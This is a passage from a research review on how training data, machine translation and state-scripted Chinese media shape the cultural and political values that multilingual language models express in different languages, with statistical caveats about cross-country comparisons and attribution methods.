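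Developers also translate text on purpose, because most languages have too little for training. *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* (2025) describes the usual procedure. The researchers chose a high-quality English collection, split each document into sentences, translated them one by one, and put the documents back together. They then trained a model from scratch on the resulting text, which covered ten languages.

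In *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) translated 155 million English web documents, about 100 billion tokens, into 36 languages, for a total of about 4.8 trillion tokens. The translated text is 182 times as large as the biggest comparable collection of ordinary web text for Maltese, and 153 times as large for Irish. Combining the two Maltese collections would produce a corpus in which about 99.5% of the text was translated from English. The rest could also include translations, since it comes from the web.

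The translations into all 36 languages also come from the same sample of English documents. Where these translations dominate the training data, a model will have learned Irish and Maltese from texts that express much the same opinions, so its values should differ less between the two languages than the values of Irish and Maltese speakers do.

Models trained on the translations do well on standard tests. Idahl and colleagues trained small models on 100 billion tokens each and compared them in Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish. Those trained on translations scored about 15% higher than those trained on ordinary web text. However, the English originals came from a carefully filtered collection, so the improvement may be due to better source material. Many of the tests were also translated from English.

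The results were different on tests written by Norwegians. Models trained on Norwegian web text were better throughout training at completing Norwegian idioms and answering quiz questions from the public broadcaster NRK. Late in training, models trained on translations did better on Norwegian adaptations of two English tests of common sense and science. Models seem to learn general knowledge well from translated text but local knowledge badly, as one would expect if translations keep the content of the English originals.

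#### What counts as an insult

Idahl and colleagues did not test values. Of the tasks in these experiments, detecting toxic language comes closest to a value judgement. Velasco and Roque (2025) studied it in *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*. They trained small models on either native Indonesian text or English text translated into Indonesian, then gave all the models the same further training on labelled examples and tested them on Indonesian messages.

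On sentiment, such as whether a review is positive, the largest translation-trained model scored 62.6% and the native one 63.7%. On toxicity, the gap was much wider:

| Training before the labelled examples | Toxicity score |
|---|---:|
| None | 41.0% |
| Translated text | 45.2% |
| Translated text, then some native text | 48.3% |
| Native text | 54.7% |

Extra training on a billion native tokens closed only about a third of the gap. Velasco and Roque attribute the result to cultural nuance, and Indonesians presumably do have their own views on what is offensive. But the model also has to learn Indonesian swear words, which machine-translated English text may rarely contain. The native model was also trained on more text, 4.3 billion tokens against 2.9 billion, though this gave it little advantage on sentiment.

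### Translationese and detectors

Translations tend to read differently from texts first written in the same language, and linguists call this translationese. A translated text often uses a smaller vocabulary and fewer idioms, and its sentences often follow the structure of the source language. Someone translating "it makes sense" into Spanish might write *hace sentido*, copying the English verb, where most Spaniards would write *tiene sentido*.

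Translationese is a feature of a text's form, while values are mostly in its content, so a good translation may show no translationese and still express foreign values.

Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen (2026), in *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*, tested whether programs can distinguish machine translations from human ones. They first tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 without giving the models any examples. The models recognised most human translations but caught only 14–30% of the machine translations in English and 14–46% in Swahili. In Spanish, they caught 56–60%.

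Such a detector is nearly useless for cleaning a corpus. On one set of Swahili sentences, Claude caught 27% of the machine translations and wrongly flagged 23% of the human ones. Suppose the same rates applied to 1,000 pages, of which 300 are machine-translated:

- machine-translated pages removed: 0.27 × 300 = 81
- human-written pages removed: 0.23 × 700 = 161
- machine-translated share of what remains: 219 / 758 ≈ 29%

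The developer would lose almost a quarter of the corpus, and the machine-translated share would fall from 30% to 29%.

Smaller programs trained specifically for the task did better, especially on passages of up to 300 tokens rather than single sentences. On English versions of EU legislation, one of them identified 94% of the translations by systems whose output it was trained on and 85% of those by other systems. But on conversational Swahili, longer passages raised its accuracy only from 59% to 62%, and random guessing would give 50%.

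Some detectors also miss good translations more often than bad ones. Given a few examples, Claude flagged 46% of the low-quality machine translations but only 17% of the high-quality ones. Filtering with such a detector would make the remaining text more fluent but not much more local.

All these programs are designed to detect machine translation, so even a perfect one would miss human translations. Evidence from outside the text is often more useful. The Yiddish pages could be identified by their web addresses, and a sentence that also exists in eight other languages is suspicious even if it reads well. Neither clue would reveal a translated novel posted once on an ordinary Swahili website.

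### What translation should do to a model's answers

Translated text should influence a model's answers in proportion to its share of the text in a language, just as text from each Spanish-speaking country does in Spanish. Suppose people rate how justifiable divorce is from 1 to 10. Native writers average 3, and the English writers whose work gets translated average 8. With 10% translated text, the model's answer is 3.5. With 40% it is 5, and with 99% it is 7.95. Answers should therefore move toward those of the source language, especially where native text is scarcest.

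The writers whose work gets translated aren't typical of people who write in English, though. If English text as a whole averages 6 on divorce, a model could answer nearly 8 in a language full of translated advice, which is more permissive than its answer in English.

The existing evidence on values is indirect and mixed. Translation could help explain the US-centric bias that Rystrøm and colleagues found in Dutch. But fewer of their models showed this bias in Danish, which has less text than Dutch, so a larger share of its text should be translated. With six models, that difference could easily be due to chance.

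Jain and Chopra's results count somewhat against the prediction. If a model's Swahili came mostly from translated English, their judge should have had difficulty distinguishing its Swahili advice from its English advice, but the judge usually identified the culture associated with the original language. However, local details such as prices may have revealed the culture, so the advice could still reflect American values.

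### Low fluency looks much the same

A model that has seen little text in a language will also be bad at the language, and that alone can make its answers look more English.

One reason is that poor fluency makes answers more random. On the divorce question, random answers would average 5.5, raising the model's score from 3 toward the English 8, just as translation would. Researchers can separate the two causes by choosing questions on which they move the answer in opposite directions. If native writers average 6 and English ones 9, translated text should raise the answer and randomness should lower it slightly.

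The other reason, which is harder to rule out, is that a model with poor Swahili may fall back on the answers it learned in English, even if it was never trained on translated text. Training on translations can also cause poor fluency. Velasco and Roque's largest translation-trained model chose the grammatical Indonesian sentence from a pair 49.7% of the time, no better than guessing, while its counterpart trained on native text did so 57.4% of the time.

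Languages whose translated text comes mainly from a language other than English could help separate the effect of translation from that of falling back on English. If a model's Basque text consisted largely of translations from Spanish, translation would pull its Basque answers toward those of Spanish writers, while falling back on English would pull them toward those of English writers. Researchers could also compare the Norwegian models that Idahl and colleagues trained, which share a design and differ only in their Norwegian training data. If the models trained on translations gave answers closer to American ones than the models trained on native text did, even on questions that all of them clearly understood, poor fluency would be an unlikely explanation.

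## Do languages spoken mainly in one country solve the problem?

Many researchers leave out shared languages and study only those spoken mainly in one country, such as Japanese, Greek or Ukrainian, so that they can compare a model's answers with a single national survey. They also hope that most of the text in such a language comes from that country.

An early study to use this remedy was *Probing Pre-trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values* (Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein, 2023). It used 13 languages, each of which was official in the country it was matched to, had most of its native speakers there or in a small region around it, and had a Wikipedia large enough for models to learn from. In *How Well Do LLMs Represent Values Across Cultures?* (2025), Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues matched 36 languages to one country each. They left out Spanish and Arabic, which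 are majority languages in more than a dozen countries. They kept Ukrainian, although Ukrainian speakers live all over the world, because they expected most Ukrainian text to come from Ukraine.

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) included a country only if at least 70% of the world's speakers of its official national language lived there and GPT-4o could translate the language reliably. These criteria left 37 countries.

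*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* applied the idea more loosely. It looked for languages "relatively exclusive" to one country, but its 20 countries include Egypt, Spain and Portugal, and most speakers of Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese live elsewhere.

### Do the answers then match the country?

Languages spoken mainly in one country mostly don't solve the problem. Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein turned survey questions into sentences with a missing word and had three small multilingual models fill it in. The models' choices differed between languages but matched the survey results only weakly.

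Kharchenko and colleagues wrote 50 requests for advice for each of five Hofstede dimensions. In one, a person asks whether to protect their family by taking a medicine that makes them ill (the collectivist choice) or refuse it (the individualist one). They put the requests to five models in each language without naming a country. They correlated the share of individualist answers with the countries' published scores, and did the same for the other dimensions.

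On individualism, the correlation was 0.48 for GPT-4 and 0.45 for GPT-4o. None of the other 23 combinations of model and dimension had a correlation above 0.06, and 16 of the 25 correlations were negative. Even with the shared languages removed, telling the model to imagine being from the country gave a higher correlation than the language did in 20 of the 25 cases.

*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* named a country in every prompt, so it can't show what language does alone. It does show how little the answers varied. Across ten models, the average scores for all 20 countries sat close together near the middle of the scale. India seemed to match well, but only because India itself is close to the world average. The study therefore scored each country with a ratio:

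ratio = country's distance from the average of all countries / model's distance from the country

By this formula, a model that gave the overall average for every country would score 1. Fifteen of the 20 countries scored below 1, so for most countries the models did worse than the overall average would have. The United States scored 1.99, and no other country scored above 1.13. These distances depend on the constants in Hofstede's formulas, so the exact figures deserve little trust, but the finding that the models' answers had a narrow spread is more reliable.

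Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, asked GPT-4o-mini to rate, from 1 to 10, how justifiable 13 kinds of behaviour are, such as divorce and bribery. They asked each question ten times in every language that survey teams had used in a country, including languages shared with other countries. They did not use Hofstede's formulas.

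English-speaking and Western European countries matched best. English did well even though one set of answers had to match Britain, Australia and the United States, which suggests that sharing a language is not the main obstacle. It probably did well because those countries resemble one another and the model tends to give Western answers.

On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, the model's answers varied much less across languages than people's do, and stayed around the range typical of Western countries. Its answers condemned tax cheating and bribes in nearly every language. On political violence, they varied more than people's do. Choosing languages spoken mainly in one country can't fix the first two patterns, because a model that gives almost the same answer in every language can't match countries that disagree.

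In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) kept languages spoken in several countries and took into account where each language's speakers live. They used a dilemma in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups. The human answers came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment with about 40 million judgements. The researchers translated 460 scenarios into 107 languages with Google Translate and tested 19 models. In one example, a model chose to save a boy over an elderly man when asked in German and Swahili, but chose the elderly man when asked in Chinese.

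Very few of the models matched human preferences well overall, and the match was about as good in small languages as in large ones. Small languages are more likely to be spoken mainly in one country, so one might expect a closer match in them. However, models are less fluent in small languages, which could have cancelled any advantage.

Waight and colleagues tested more directly whether it helps if a language is spoken mainly in one country. They asked three models, in 56 languages, at what age a child should receive a particular dose of a vaccine. For doses where the official schedule in the language's main country differs from the American one, GPT-4o gave that country's answer about 8% of the time when 60% of the language's speakers lived there, and about 17% of the time when 98% did. Concentration in one country roughly doubled the influence of local text, but the models still gave the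 American answer more than half the time. The questions were about facts, and the models may well treat values differently.

### Press freedom and praise for governments

Waight and colleagues mainly study how models describe governments. For each of their 37 countries, they gave two OpenAI and two Anthropic models about 134 prompts on the country, its institutions and its leaders, each in English and in the national language. They translated answers so that each pair was in the same language, and a judge model chose the answer more favourable to the country.

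The answer in the national language was usually more favourable than the English one in countries where the press has little freedom. In countries with a free press, the two were about equally favourable, or the English answer was slightly more so.

State control of the media could produce this pattern, but so could several other things. English text might be unusually hostile to undemocratic countries. People in those countries might sincerely approve of their governments and say so online. Some languages might also sound more positive about everything.

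Waight and colleagues checked the first two possibilities. The pattern remained when they replaced English with Spanish as the language of comparison, and it remained in three of the four models when they used Chinese. When they asked about the United States in the same national languages, the link with press freedom mostly disappeared, so these languages do not simply produce more positive answers about any country. Answers about China were somewhat more favourable in the languages of less free countries.

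These checks can't distinguish the effect of state media from that of sincere approval, because both would make answers about a country's own government more favourable. To separate the two effects, the researchers needed text they knew the state had written, which they found in China.

### Following the state's words into a model

China's Publicity Department sends newspapers scripts to print. Waight and colleagues started with about 530,000 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to such scripts, then added about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They call both kinds of text state-coordinated media.

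They compared these articles with the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models. Two documents counted as a match if they shared many five-word sequences. Two research assistants judged that at least 86% of the pairs just above the threshold for a match contained text copied from one document to the other or from a common source.

More than 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the Chinese total and about 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, between 3% and 24% matched, depending on the name. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

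Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. In most of the rest, the text had apparently spread from elsewhere, often as passages mixed with unrelated content. A researcher trying to trace a model's values to a population could therefore correctly identify a page as coming from a private Chinese website and still not know that the government had written part of it.

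Companies don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested whether commercial models had memorised the same material. They took 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and gave models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of these phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web.

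A model could complete a phrase it had never seen if only one ending were likely, but the state phrases had more possible endings in CulturaX than the ordinary ones did. The models' correct completions are therefore good evidence that they had seen the state phrases in training, though they don't show that the phrases changed what the models say about China.

### Training a model on scripted news

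To test for such a change, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that had seen very little Chinese. They made three versions, each with up to 64,000 additional Chinese documents:

- newspaper articles that the state had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
- ordinary web pages from CulturaX that did not match the state-coordinated articles

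They gave every version the same post-training, mostly in English, and asked each one 144 questions in Chinese about China. GPT-4o then compared each answer with the one from the original model, which had received the same post-training.

All three kinds of text made the model's answers more favourable to the Chinese government, but scripted news articles had the strongest effect. After training on only 6,400 of them, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original model did almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on web pages answered that it was, while the one trained on scripted news answered that China was a democratic country.

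The difference between the versions was not this clear on every question. When asked whether local elections in China are fair, the version trained on ordinary web pages called them fair and just, while the version trained on unscripted news mentioned some problems. The result is based on the average over many questions.

The scripted articles were in simplified Chinese, but they changed answers in traditional Chinese and Japanese almost as clearly, and in Korean to a lesser extent. These languages share some written characters with simplified Chinese, so a model breaks their text into some of the same pieces. Answers in English also changed, but less.

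The experiment can't reproduce how a commercial model learns. Llama 2 is small, and the researchers added the scripted articles near the end of its training, when new text tends to have more influence. The results were similar with the newer Llama 3.1, but the effect was weaker when the researchers translated the post-training examples into Chinese, so companies that do more post-training in Chinese may reduce the influence of scripted text.

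### What commercial models say in Chinese

Commercial models should be more favourable to China's government in Chinese than in English if state-coordinated media has influenced them. Waight and colleagues preregistered this prediction. They put questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages and translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing the original language. The assistants chose the originally Chinese answer 75.3% of the time on questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, on other questions.

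When a model judged the answers instead of people, the Chinese answer won 84% of comparisons for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude 3 Opus. It won less often for the smaller models from the same two companies. The same pattern appeared with 822 questions from ChatGPT users and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites, so it doesn't depend on how the researchers worded their own questions.

These models are now old, but the team has since repeated the main tests on current ones. According to co-author Messing, every current model still gives more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese. The models also complete far more of the memorised phrases. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers in the national language is −0.89.

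The new figures aren't fully comparable with the old ones. The project's page *Cross-National Audit* explains that the new version leaves out every question that a model refused in either language, while the original kept them. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions and GPT-5.5 only 2.5%. If DeepSeek refuses mainly the most sensitive questions, its remaining answers may be misleading.

DeepSeek V4 Pro was also the most favourable to China of nine current models, in both English and Chinese. Its developer may have contributed to this, and comparing a model's answers in two languages would miss any influence that affects both equally.

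### State control or popular opinion?

The correlation across countries shows only that favourable answers and controlled media occur together. The Chinese studies give evidence for the steps linking them. The state writes particular articles, their wording appears in training data, commercial models have memorised some of it, and training on such articles makes a model more favourable to the government. Commercial models' answers also differ between Chinese and English in the way this process would produce. Each step has another possible explanation, but the whole chain would be wrong only if there were a separate coincidence at each step.

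This chain of evidence also suggests that the favourable answers come from control of the media rather than from popular culture. Scripted articles had a clearly larger effect than ordinary web pages, and a larger effect than other newspaper articles on similar subjects. They should have had no more effect than the web pages if the favourable answers came only from what ordinary Chinese people think. The matching text is also concentrated on leaders and institutions, the subjects the state controls most tightly, rather than on football.

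Popular opinion may still contribute. Ordinary Chinese web pages also made the model more favourable, and some of their writers presumably meant what they wrote. But those pages come from a censored internet, where critics are less likely to publish and censors may delete what critics post. The experiment had no Chinese text from writers free of such control. Training a fourth version on political writing from Taiwan, converted to simplified characters, would help, although people in Taiwan also have different opinions about Beijing.

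Even if nearly all of a language's writers live in one country, the language can still give a model values that the country's people don't hold. A national survey might reveal the difference, but people who fear their government may not answer honestly. Waight and colleagues asked only about politics, and state media may have much less effect on what a model says about divorce or raising children.

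### What the remedy leaves unsolved

The 70% rule is based on where a language's speakers live, but its writers may live elsewhere. About 71% of Chinese speakers live in mainland China, yet most contributors to Chinese Wikipedia seem to be outside it, in Taiwan, Hong Kong and other places. Emigrants pose a similar problem for Persian.

The rule also does not depend on how many of a country's people speak the language. Afrikaans qualifies as South Africa's language in the 37-country audit because most Afrikaans speakers live there, but most South Africans speak something else at home. Urdu qualifies for Pakistan, where most people have a different mother tongue.

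Ukraine and Kazakhstan are also among the 37. In the survey data that Vicario and colleagues used, 46% of the interviews in Ukraine and 47% in Kazakhstan were in Russian. Their national averages therefore mix answers in two languages, as Belgium's does. Vicario and colleagues averaged the model's answers over both languages in the same proportions. This makes the comparison fairer for each country as a whole, but it can still hide errors about each language group.

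Translated text may be a bigger problem in languages spoken mainly in one country than in shared languages, because many of them have few speakers and little original text. Switching from Spanish to Maltese removes the uncertainty about which country the text comes from, but may add greater uncertainty about who originally wrote it.

The remedy also excludes many of the most widely used languages. The 37-country audit has no English, Spanish, Arabic, French, German or Russian. Results from Latvian and Georgian can't show whose values a model expresses in Spanish, because Spanish is spoken across many countries, while Latvian and Georgian are each spoken mainly in one. Portuguese qualifies because most of its speakers live in Brazil, but the comparison then has no separate language to represent Portugal, Angola or Mozambique.

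### Related languages are not separate evidence

A pattern in 36 languages is less likely to be a coincidence than the same pattern in three, but only if the 36 are reasonably independent. They may not be, because neighbouring countries share history, religion and trade, and related languages inherit features from a common ancestor. Anthropologists call this lack of independence Galton's problem.

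In a well-known paper, *The Effect of Language on Economic Behavior* (2013), the economist Keith Chen divided languages by how they mark the future. English speakers usually say that it will rain tomorrow, while German speakers can say the equivalent of "it rains tomorrow". Chen proposed that speakers of languages like German feel closer to the future and so save more. He found that they did save more, both when he compared countries and when he compared similar people in the same country who spoke different languages.

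German, Dutch, Danish, Swedish and Norwegian are related, and their speakers live in wealthy neighbouring countries. These speakers may have inherited their grammar from one source and their saving habits from a shared history, without either affecting the other. In that case, counting the five languages as separate pieces of evidence exaggerates the support for Chen's idea.

Suppose a study has 36 languages in six families of six. All the languages in a family treat the future in the same way, and their speakers' saving habits correlate at 0.5 within the family. The number of independent languages that this is roughly worth is:

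effective number = 36 / (1 + (6 − 1) × 0.5) ≈ 10

To pass the usual test of statistical significance, a correlation must reach 0.33 with 36 independent languages and 0.63 with ten. A correlation of 0.4 would therefore be significant with 36 languages, but with ten it could easily be due to chance.

Chen later retested his result with two linguists in *Future Tense and Economic Decisions* (Roberts, Winters and Chen, 2015). When they controlled for the history and geography of the languages, the link with saving generally weakened. It was no longer significant under the strictest tests, though it remained significant in several others. They recommended experiments or case studies rather than more large comparisons of this kind.

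Some research on language models makes the problem worse by treating each answer as an independent data point. Kharchenko and colleagues mark a correlation of −0.04 as highly significant. A correlation that small would need more than 6,000 independent data points to be highly significant, and they had 36 countries.

Waight and colleagues handle this better by checking that their result holds when they treat all the answers about one country as related. But they still treat the countries as independent of one another. The six countries with the freest press are all Nordic or Baltic (Sweden, Norway, Denmark, Finland, Estonia and Lithuania). The six with the least free press include India and Pakistan, whose languages Hindi and Urdu are very similar, and Türkiye and Turkmenistan, whose languages are also related.

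A correlation of −0.89 would be statistically significant even if the 38 countries amounted to only ten independent observations, so chance is not a plausible explanation. A regional cause is harder to rule out, because Nordic and Baltic countries share more than a free press, and any of these other similarities could affect how people there write about their governments. Comparing related languages from countries with different levels of press freedom would help. For example, Hungarian is distantly related to Finnish and Estonian, but the press is less free in Hungary than in Finland or Estonia.

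Adding text in one language can also change a model's answers in another, even without any influence between the countries where the languages are spoken. In the Llama experiment, adding Chinese government scripts changed what the model said in Japanese, although nobody had added any Japanese text. A model's Japanese and Chinese answers are therefore not independent evidence about Japan and China, even though each language is spoken mainly in one country.

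## What do experiments on training data and model internals show?

Changing the language of a prompt changes many possible causes at once, so it can't show where a model's answer came from. If a researcher trains two models that differ only in their training text, any reliable difference in their answers must come from that text. Waight and colleagues applied this logic by training versions of Llama 2 on different kinds of Chinese documents.

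The ideal experiment would vary the language of the training text and the country of its writers separately, then measure the values the model expresses. No published study seems to have done all of this, but researchers have varied the country while keeping the language fixed, and varied the language while keeping the content fixed.

### English news from four continents

For *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained models from scratch on English-language news from Africa, America, Asia or Europe. The African articles came from Nigeria, South Africa, Kenya, Ghana and Tanzania, and the European ones only from the United Kingdom and Ireland. They trained every model on 41.9 billion tokens, so none benefited from extra training.

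They then measured each model's perplexity, which is how badly it predicts a text, on news it hadn't seen. A perplexity of 10 means the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely next tokens. Every model had lower perplexity on news from its own continent than models from other continents did.

English news therefore differs enough between continents for a model to learn the difference. This must be true if the values a model expresses in English are a blend of several countries' values. But much of the difference could be in the names of politicians, places and football teams, so a model could predict Kenyan news well without learning any Kenyan opinions.

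Equal budgets also don't make the training text equally varied. The African collection had about 4 million articles and the American one about 10 million, so the African model probably trained on each article more times.

Mukherjee and colleagues also trained models on articles from all four continents together, with and without a label above each article giving its web address, country and continent. They tested these models on 1,700 questions whose answers depend on a country that the question doesn't name. In one question, a province expands full-day kindergarten for four- and five-year-olds, and the model has to pick the programme's name. The name is JK-SK in Canada and Pre-K-K in the United States.

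The researchers asked the question twice for each pair of countries, each time with a label above it naming one of the two. A model passed if it scored the Canadian name above the American one under the Canada label, and the reverse under the United States label.

| Model size | Trained without labels | Trained with labels |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.04% | 7.78% |
| 3 billion parameters | 21.36% | 24.13% |

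Both models in each row were given the country when answering, so the gains of 1.7 and 2.8 points come from the labels in training. These gains are small, and with only one training run per model, it is hard to know how much another run would change them. Tripling the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) helped much more than the labels did.

The web address alone worked nearly as well as all three labels. About 43% of the addresses contained a country code, and an address also identifies the newspaper. But labels couldn't replace text, since models trained without a continent's text were worse at predicting its news whether or not they had labels.

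Even without labels, news contains clues about its origin. A simple classifier that used only a model's internal activations at the end of a headline identified the continent it came from 67.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 91.5% when the web address was included, but this is less impressive because the address often reveals the country.

#### Facts more than values

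MAPLE's main test covers facts, and its side tests on values are harder to interpret. At 3 billion parameters, the labels raised accuracy on international opinion questions by 8.4 points but barely changed the score on a test based on the World Values Survey. On a map of countries' values, the labels cut the average distance between the model and the country it was meant to represent from 5.79 to 2.61.

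These comparisons are between a model that had labels in both training and the prompt and a model that had them in neither, so they can't separate what the model learned in training from the effect of naming the country in the prompt. The unlabelled models also landed outside the range of real countries on the map, so some of the improvement may only mean that the labelled models gave more sensible answers. Even the labelled models' answers were often closer to another country's than to the right country's.

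### The same sentences in four languages

Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024) did the reverse in *The Echoes of Multilinguality*. They used Wikipedia articles, the Bible and the Quran, with the same content in Farsi, Korean, Hindi and Russian. They gave mT5, a multilingual Google model, a short period of further training (fine-tuning) on 2,000 or 10,000 sentences in one language at a time.

Before and after, they tested the model in 13 languages with 237 sentences based on the World Values Survey. In each sentence, the model chose between two words, as in "It is important/unimportant to do interesting work."

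Fine-tuning on the same Bible passages in different languages, such as Korean and Russian, mostly changed the same answers. Only 14% of the changed answers were unique to one fine-tuning language. If the language of a text carried values of its own, the changed answers should have differed more between languages.

If each language had changed a random quarter of the answers, 42% of the changes would have been unique to one language, since the chance that an answer stayed the same in the other three is 0.75³. The real figure is far lower, so the four languages tended to change the same answers.

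The choice of text mattered less than one might expect if the shared content explained the changes in answers. Fine-tuning on 2,000 sentences changed 7–35% of answers when the text came from Wikipedia and 9–43% when it came from scripture. Among the English news sources, Reuters, the most neutral of the three, tended to change more answers than the left-leaning New Yorker or the right-leaning Fox News.

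A better explanation may be that the model only slightly preferred some of its original answers. If a model prefers "important" to "unimportant" by 51% to 49%, almost any further training can reverse its choice. The answers that changed also differed between test languages, and Farsi answers changed far more than others whatever the model was fine-tuned on. Choenni and colleagues suspect that the model's answers are less confident in some languages.

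Fine-tuning on scripture didn't reliably move the model's answers toward those of the people who read it, either. After fine-tuning on the Quran, the correlation between the model's Urdu answers and Pakistani survey results fell by 0.08. The correlation between its Tagalog answers and the same Pakistani results rose by 0.26, although Tagalog is a language of the mostly Christian Philippines. The texts' effects differed most on religious questions, so content probably had some influence. But all the correlations with human answers stayed low, so it's hard to conclude much from their changes.

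#### Later experiments

More recent work also suggests that training in one language affects others, though the effects don't follow cultural ties. *MET* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a Chinese model with 4 billion parameters, on moral reasoning in one language at a time. Training in either Korean or Hindi, which both put the verb last, raised scores in the other by 2.1 points. Despite China and Korea's shared Confucian history, training in Chinese raised Korean scores by only 0.8 points, and training in Korean slightly lowered Chinese scores. This is weak evidence that similar grammar helps, because the study covered only six languages and the gains were small. The scores also measure skill at a task rather than the values a model expresses.

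*Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) took a model that had extra training on compassion and fine-tuned it on English examples of either helpful answers or computer code. Training on helpful answers eroded the model's compassion, while training on code mostly didn't. The same difference appeared on test items in languages such as Arabic, Hindi and Thai. English post-training can therefore change the values a model expresses in other languages.

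### Tracing an answer back to documents

Training a new model for every possible cause would be far too expensive. Training data attribution tries to estimate from a finished model which documents influenced an answer. In principle:

influence of a document = score for the answer after training on everything − score after training on everything except that document

The score is how probable the model makes the answer. With 100 million documents, calculating this exactly would take 100 million extra rounds of training.

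Influence functions, the best-known shortcut, use the model's gradients instead. A gradient shows how each parameter would have to change to make a piece of text more probable. In simplified form:

influence ≈ (gradient for the answer) × (inverse curvature) × (gradient for the document)

A document gets a high score if the parameter changes that make it more probable also make the answer more probable. The curvature term accounts for how strongly the rest of the training data constrains each parameter. It is too large to compute exactly for a language model, so researchers approximate it.

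*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes several alternatives, including methods that follow the model through training and methods that train many models on random parts of the data. Suppose a researcher trains 200 small models, each on a random half of a corpus. The average rating for obedience is 6.2 among models trained on Egyptian forum posts and 5.8 among the rest. Because the posts were assigned at random, she can estimate that they raised the average rating by 0.4 points.

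Training models on random parts of the data is also a good way to check the shortcuts, because a shortcut that works should predict how the retrained models answer. Another check is whether the shortcut finds documents known to contain a particular fact. This second check is harder to use for values, because no particular document contains the model's attitude to divorce, for example.

#### How far to trust the scores

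Influence scores are often poor predictors of what happens when researchers remove documents or give them more weight. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the scores corresponded only weakly to the actual results.

*Under the Influence* (2026), which describes itself as the first systematic evaluation of influence functions for pretraining, raises the problem that a document may score highly because it shares a different feature with the question, one that merely co-occurs with the feature of interest. If Hindi forum posts about parents score highly for a Hindi answer about obedience, the reason could be the writers' opinions, the Hindi, the informal tone or the mention of parents. The same confounds make prompt experiments hard to interpret.

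General attitudes may also be harder to trace than facts. A model could learn Kenya's capital from a few documents, but the attitude it expresses towards obedience probably comes from millions, each with a tiny influence. The 100 highest-scoring documents could then be a poor sample of those that shaped the answer.

#### Attribution across languages

Choenni and colleagues used an attribution method called TRAK to find the 100 sentences that most influenced each changed answer. When two fine-tuning languages changed the same answer, fewer than 5% of the influential sentences were translations of each other. That is close to chance, since two random sets of 100 sentences drawn from the same 2,000 would share 5% on average, or 1% if drawn from 10,000.

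Within one fine-tuning language, by contrast, the same sentences often influenced answers in different test languages. The overlap reached 62% for the Russian Bible. Choenni and colleagues conclude that the meaning of the sentences may not be the main cause of the changes. Their conclusion fits the idea that fine-tuning changed answers that were already unstable, though unreliable attribution scores could also produce the low overlap between fine-tuning languages.

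Larger models seem to share more of what they learn between languages. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) took the English passages that most influenced a model's answer to an English question, then measured their influence on its answers to the same question in Korean and Turkish. The passages had almost no influence on the Korean and Turkish answers in a model with 810 million parameters. Their influence grew with model size, up to the largest model tested, which had 52 billion parameters.

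If values behave the same way, English-language writers may strongly influence a large model's Korean answer, even if its Korean training text contains no translations. Cleaning up the Korean text wouldn't remove that influence.

#### Matching phrases

Searching the training data for phrases from an answer is simpler, provided the developer has published the data. *One Model, Many Morals* did this for moral judgements by OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion parameters. For English answers, 96.4% of the matching documents came from pretraining and 2.8% from post-training. Answers in other languages matched more documents from the later stages of training.

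OLMo's pretraining text is overwhelmingly English, so answers in other languages have less text to match. Fewer matches therefore don't show that post-training shapes values more in those languages than in English. A matching phrase also doesn't show that the document containing it influenced the answer. Thousands of pages contain "it is wrong to lie", and removing any one of them would probably not change the answer.

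Phrase matching works better for concrete associations. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024) examined what another OLMo model wrote about food and clothing in 110 cultures. The model named more items it had memorised as belonging to a culture when that culture appeared often in the training data, and it named none for some rare cultures. It also named very common items regardless of culture, which would make many cultures look alike.

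### Do models store language and culture separately?

Researchers can also look inside a trained model. If separate parts handled the Persian language and Iranian culture, they might be able to change one without changing the other.

Namazifard and Galke (2025) looked for such parts in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*. A neuron here is a small computing unit that is active for some text and inactive for other text. They fed four models Wikipedia articles in English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian, and recorded how often each neuron was active in each language. Then they calculated its entropy:

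entropy = −Σ p × log p

Here p is each language's share of the neuron's activity. A neuron that is active equally often in all six languages has an entropy of log 6 (about 1.79), and a neuron that is active in only one has 0. The 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy counted as language neurons.

They found culture neurons in the same way, using proverbs, poems, survey statements and other texts associated with each of six cultures. On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons were not also language neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, switching off only these neurons made the model worse at predicting text from the culture concerned. The effect was about 76% as large as that of switching off all of that culture's neurons. Switching off random neurons had almost no effect.

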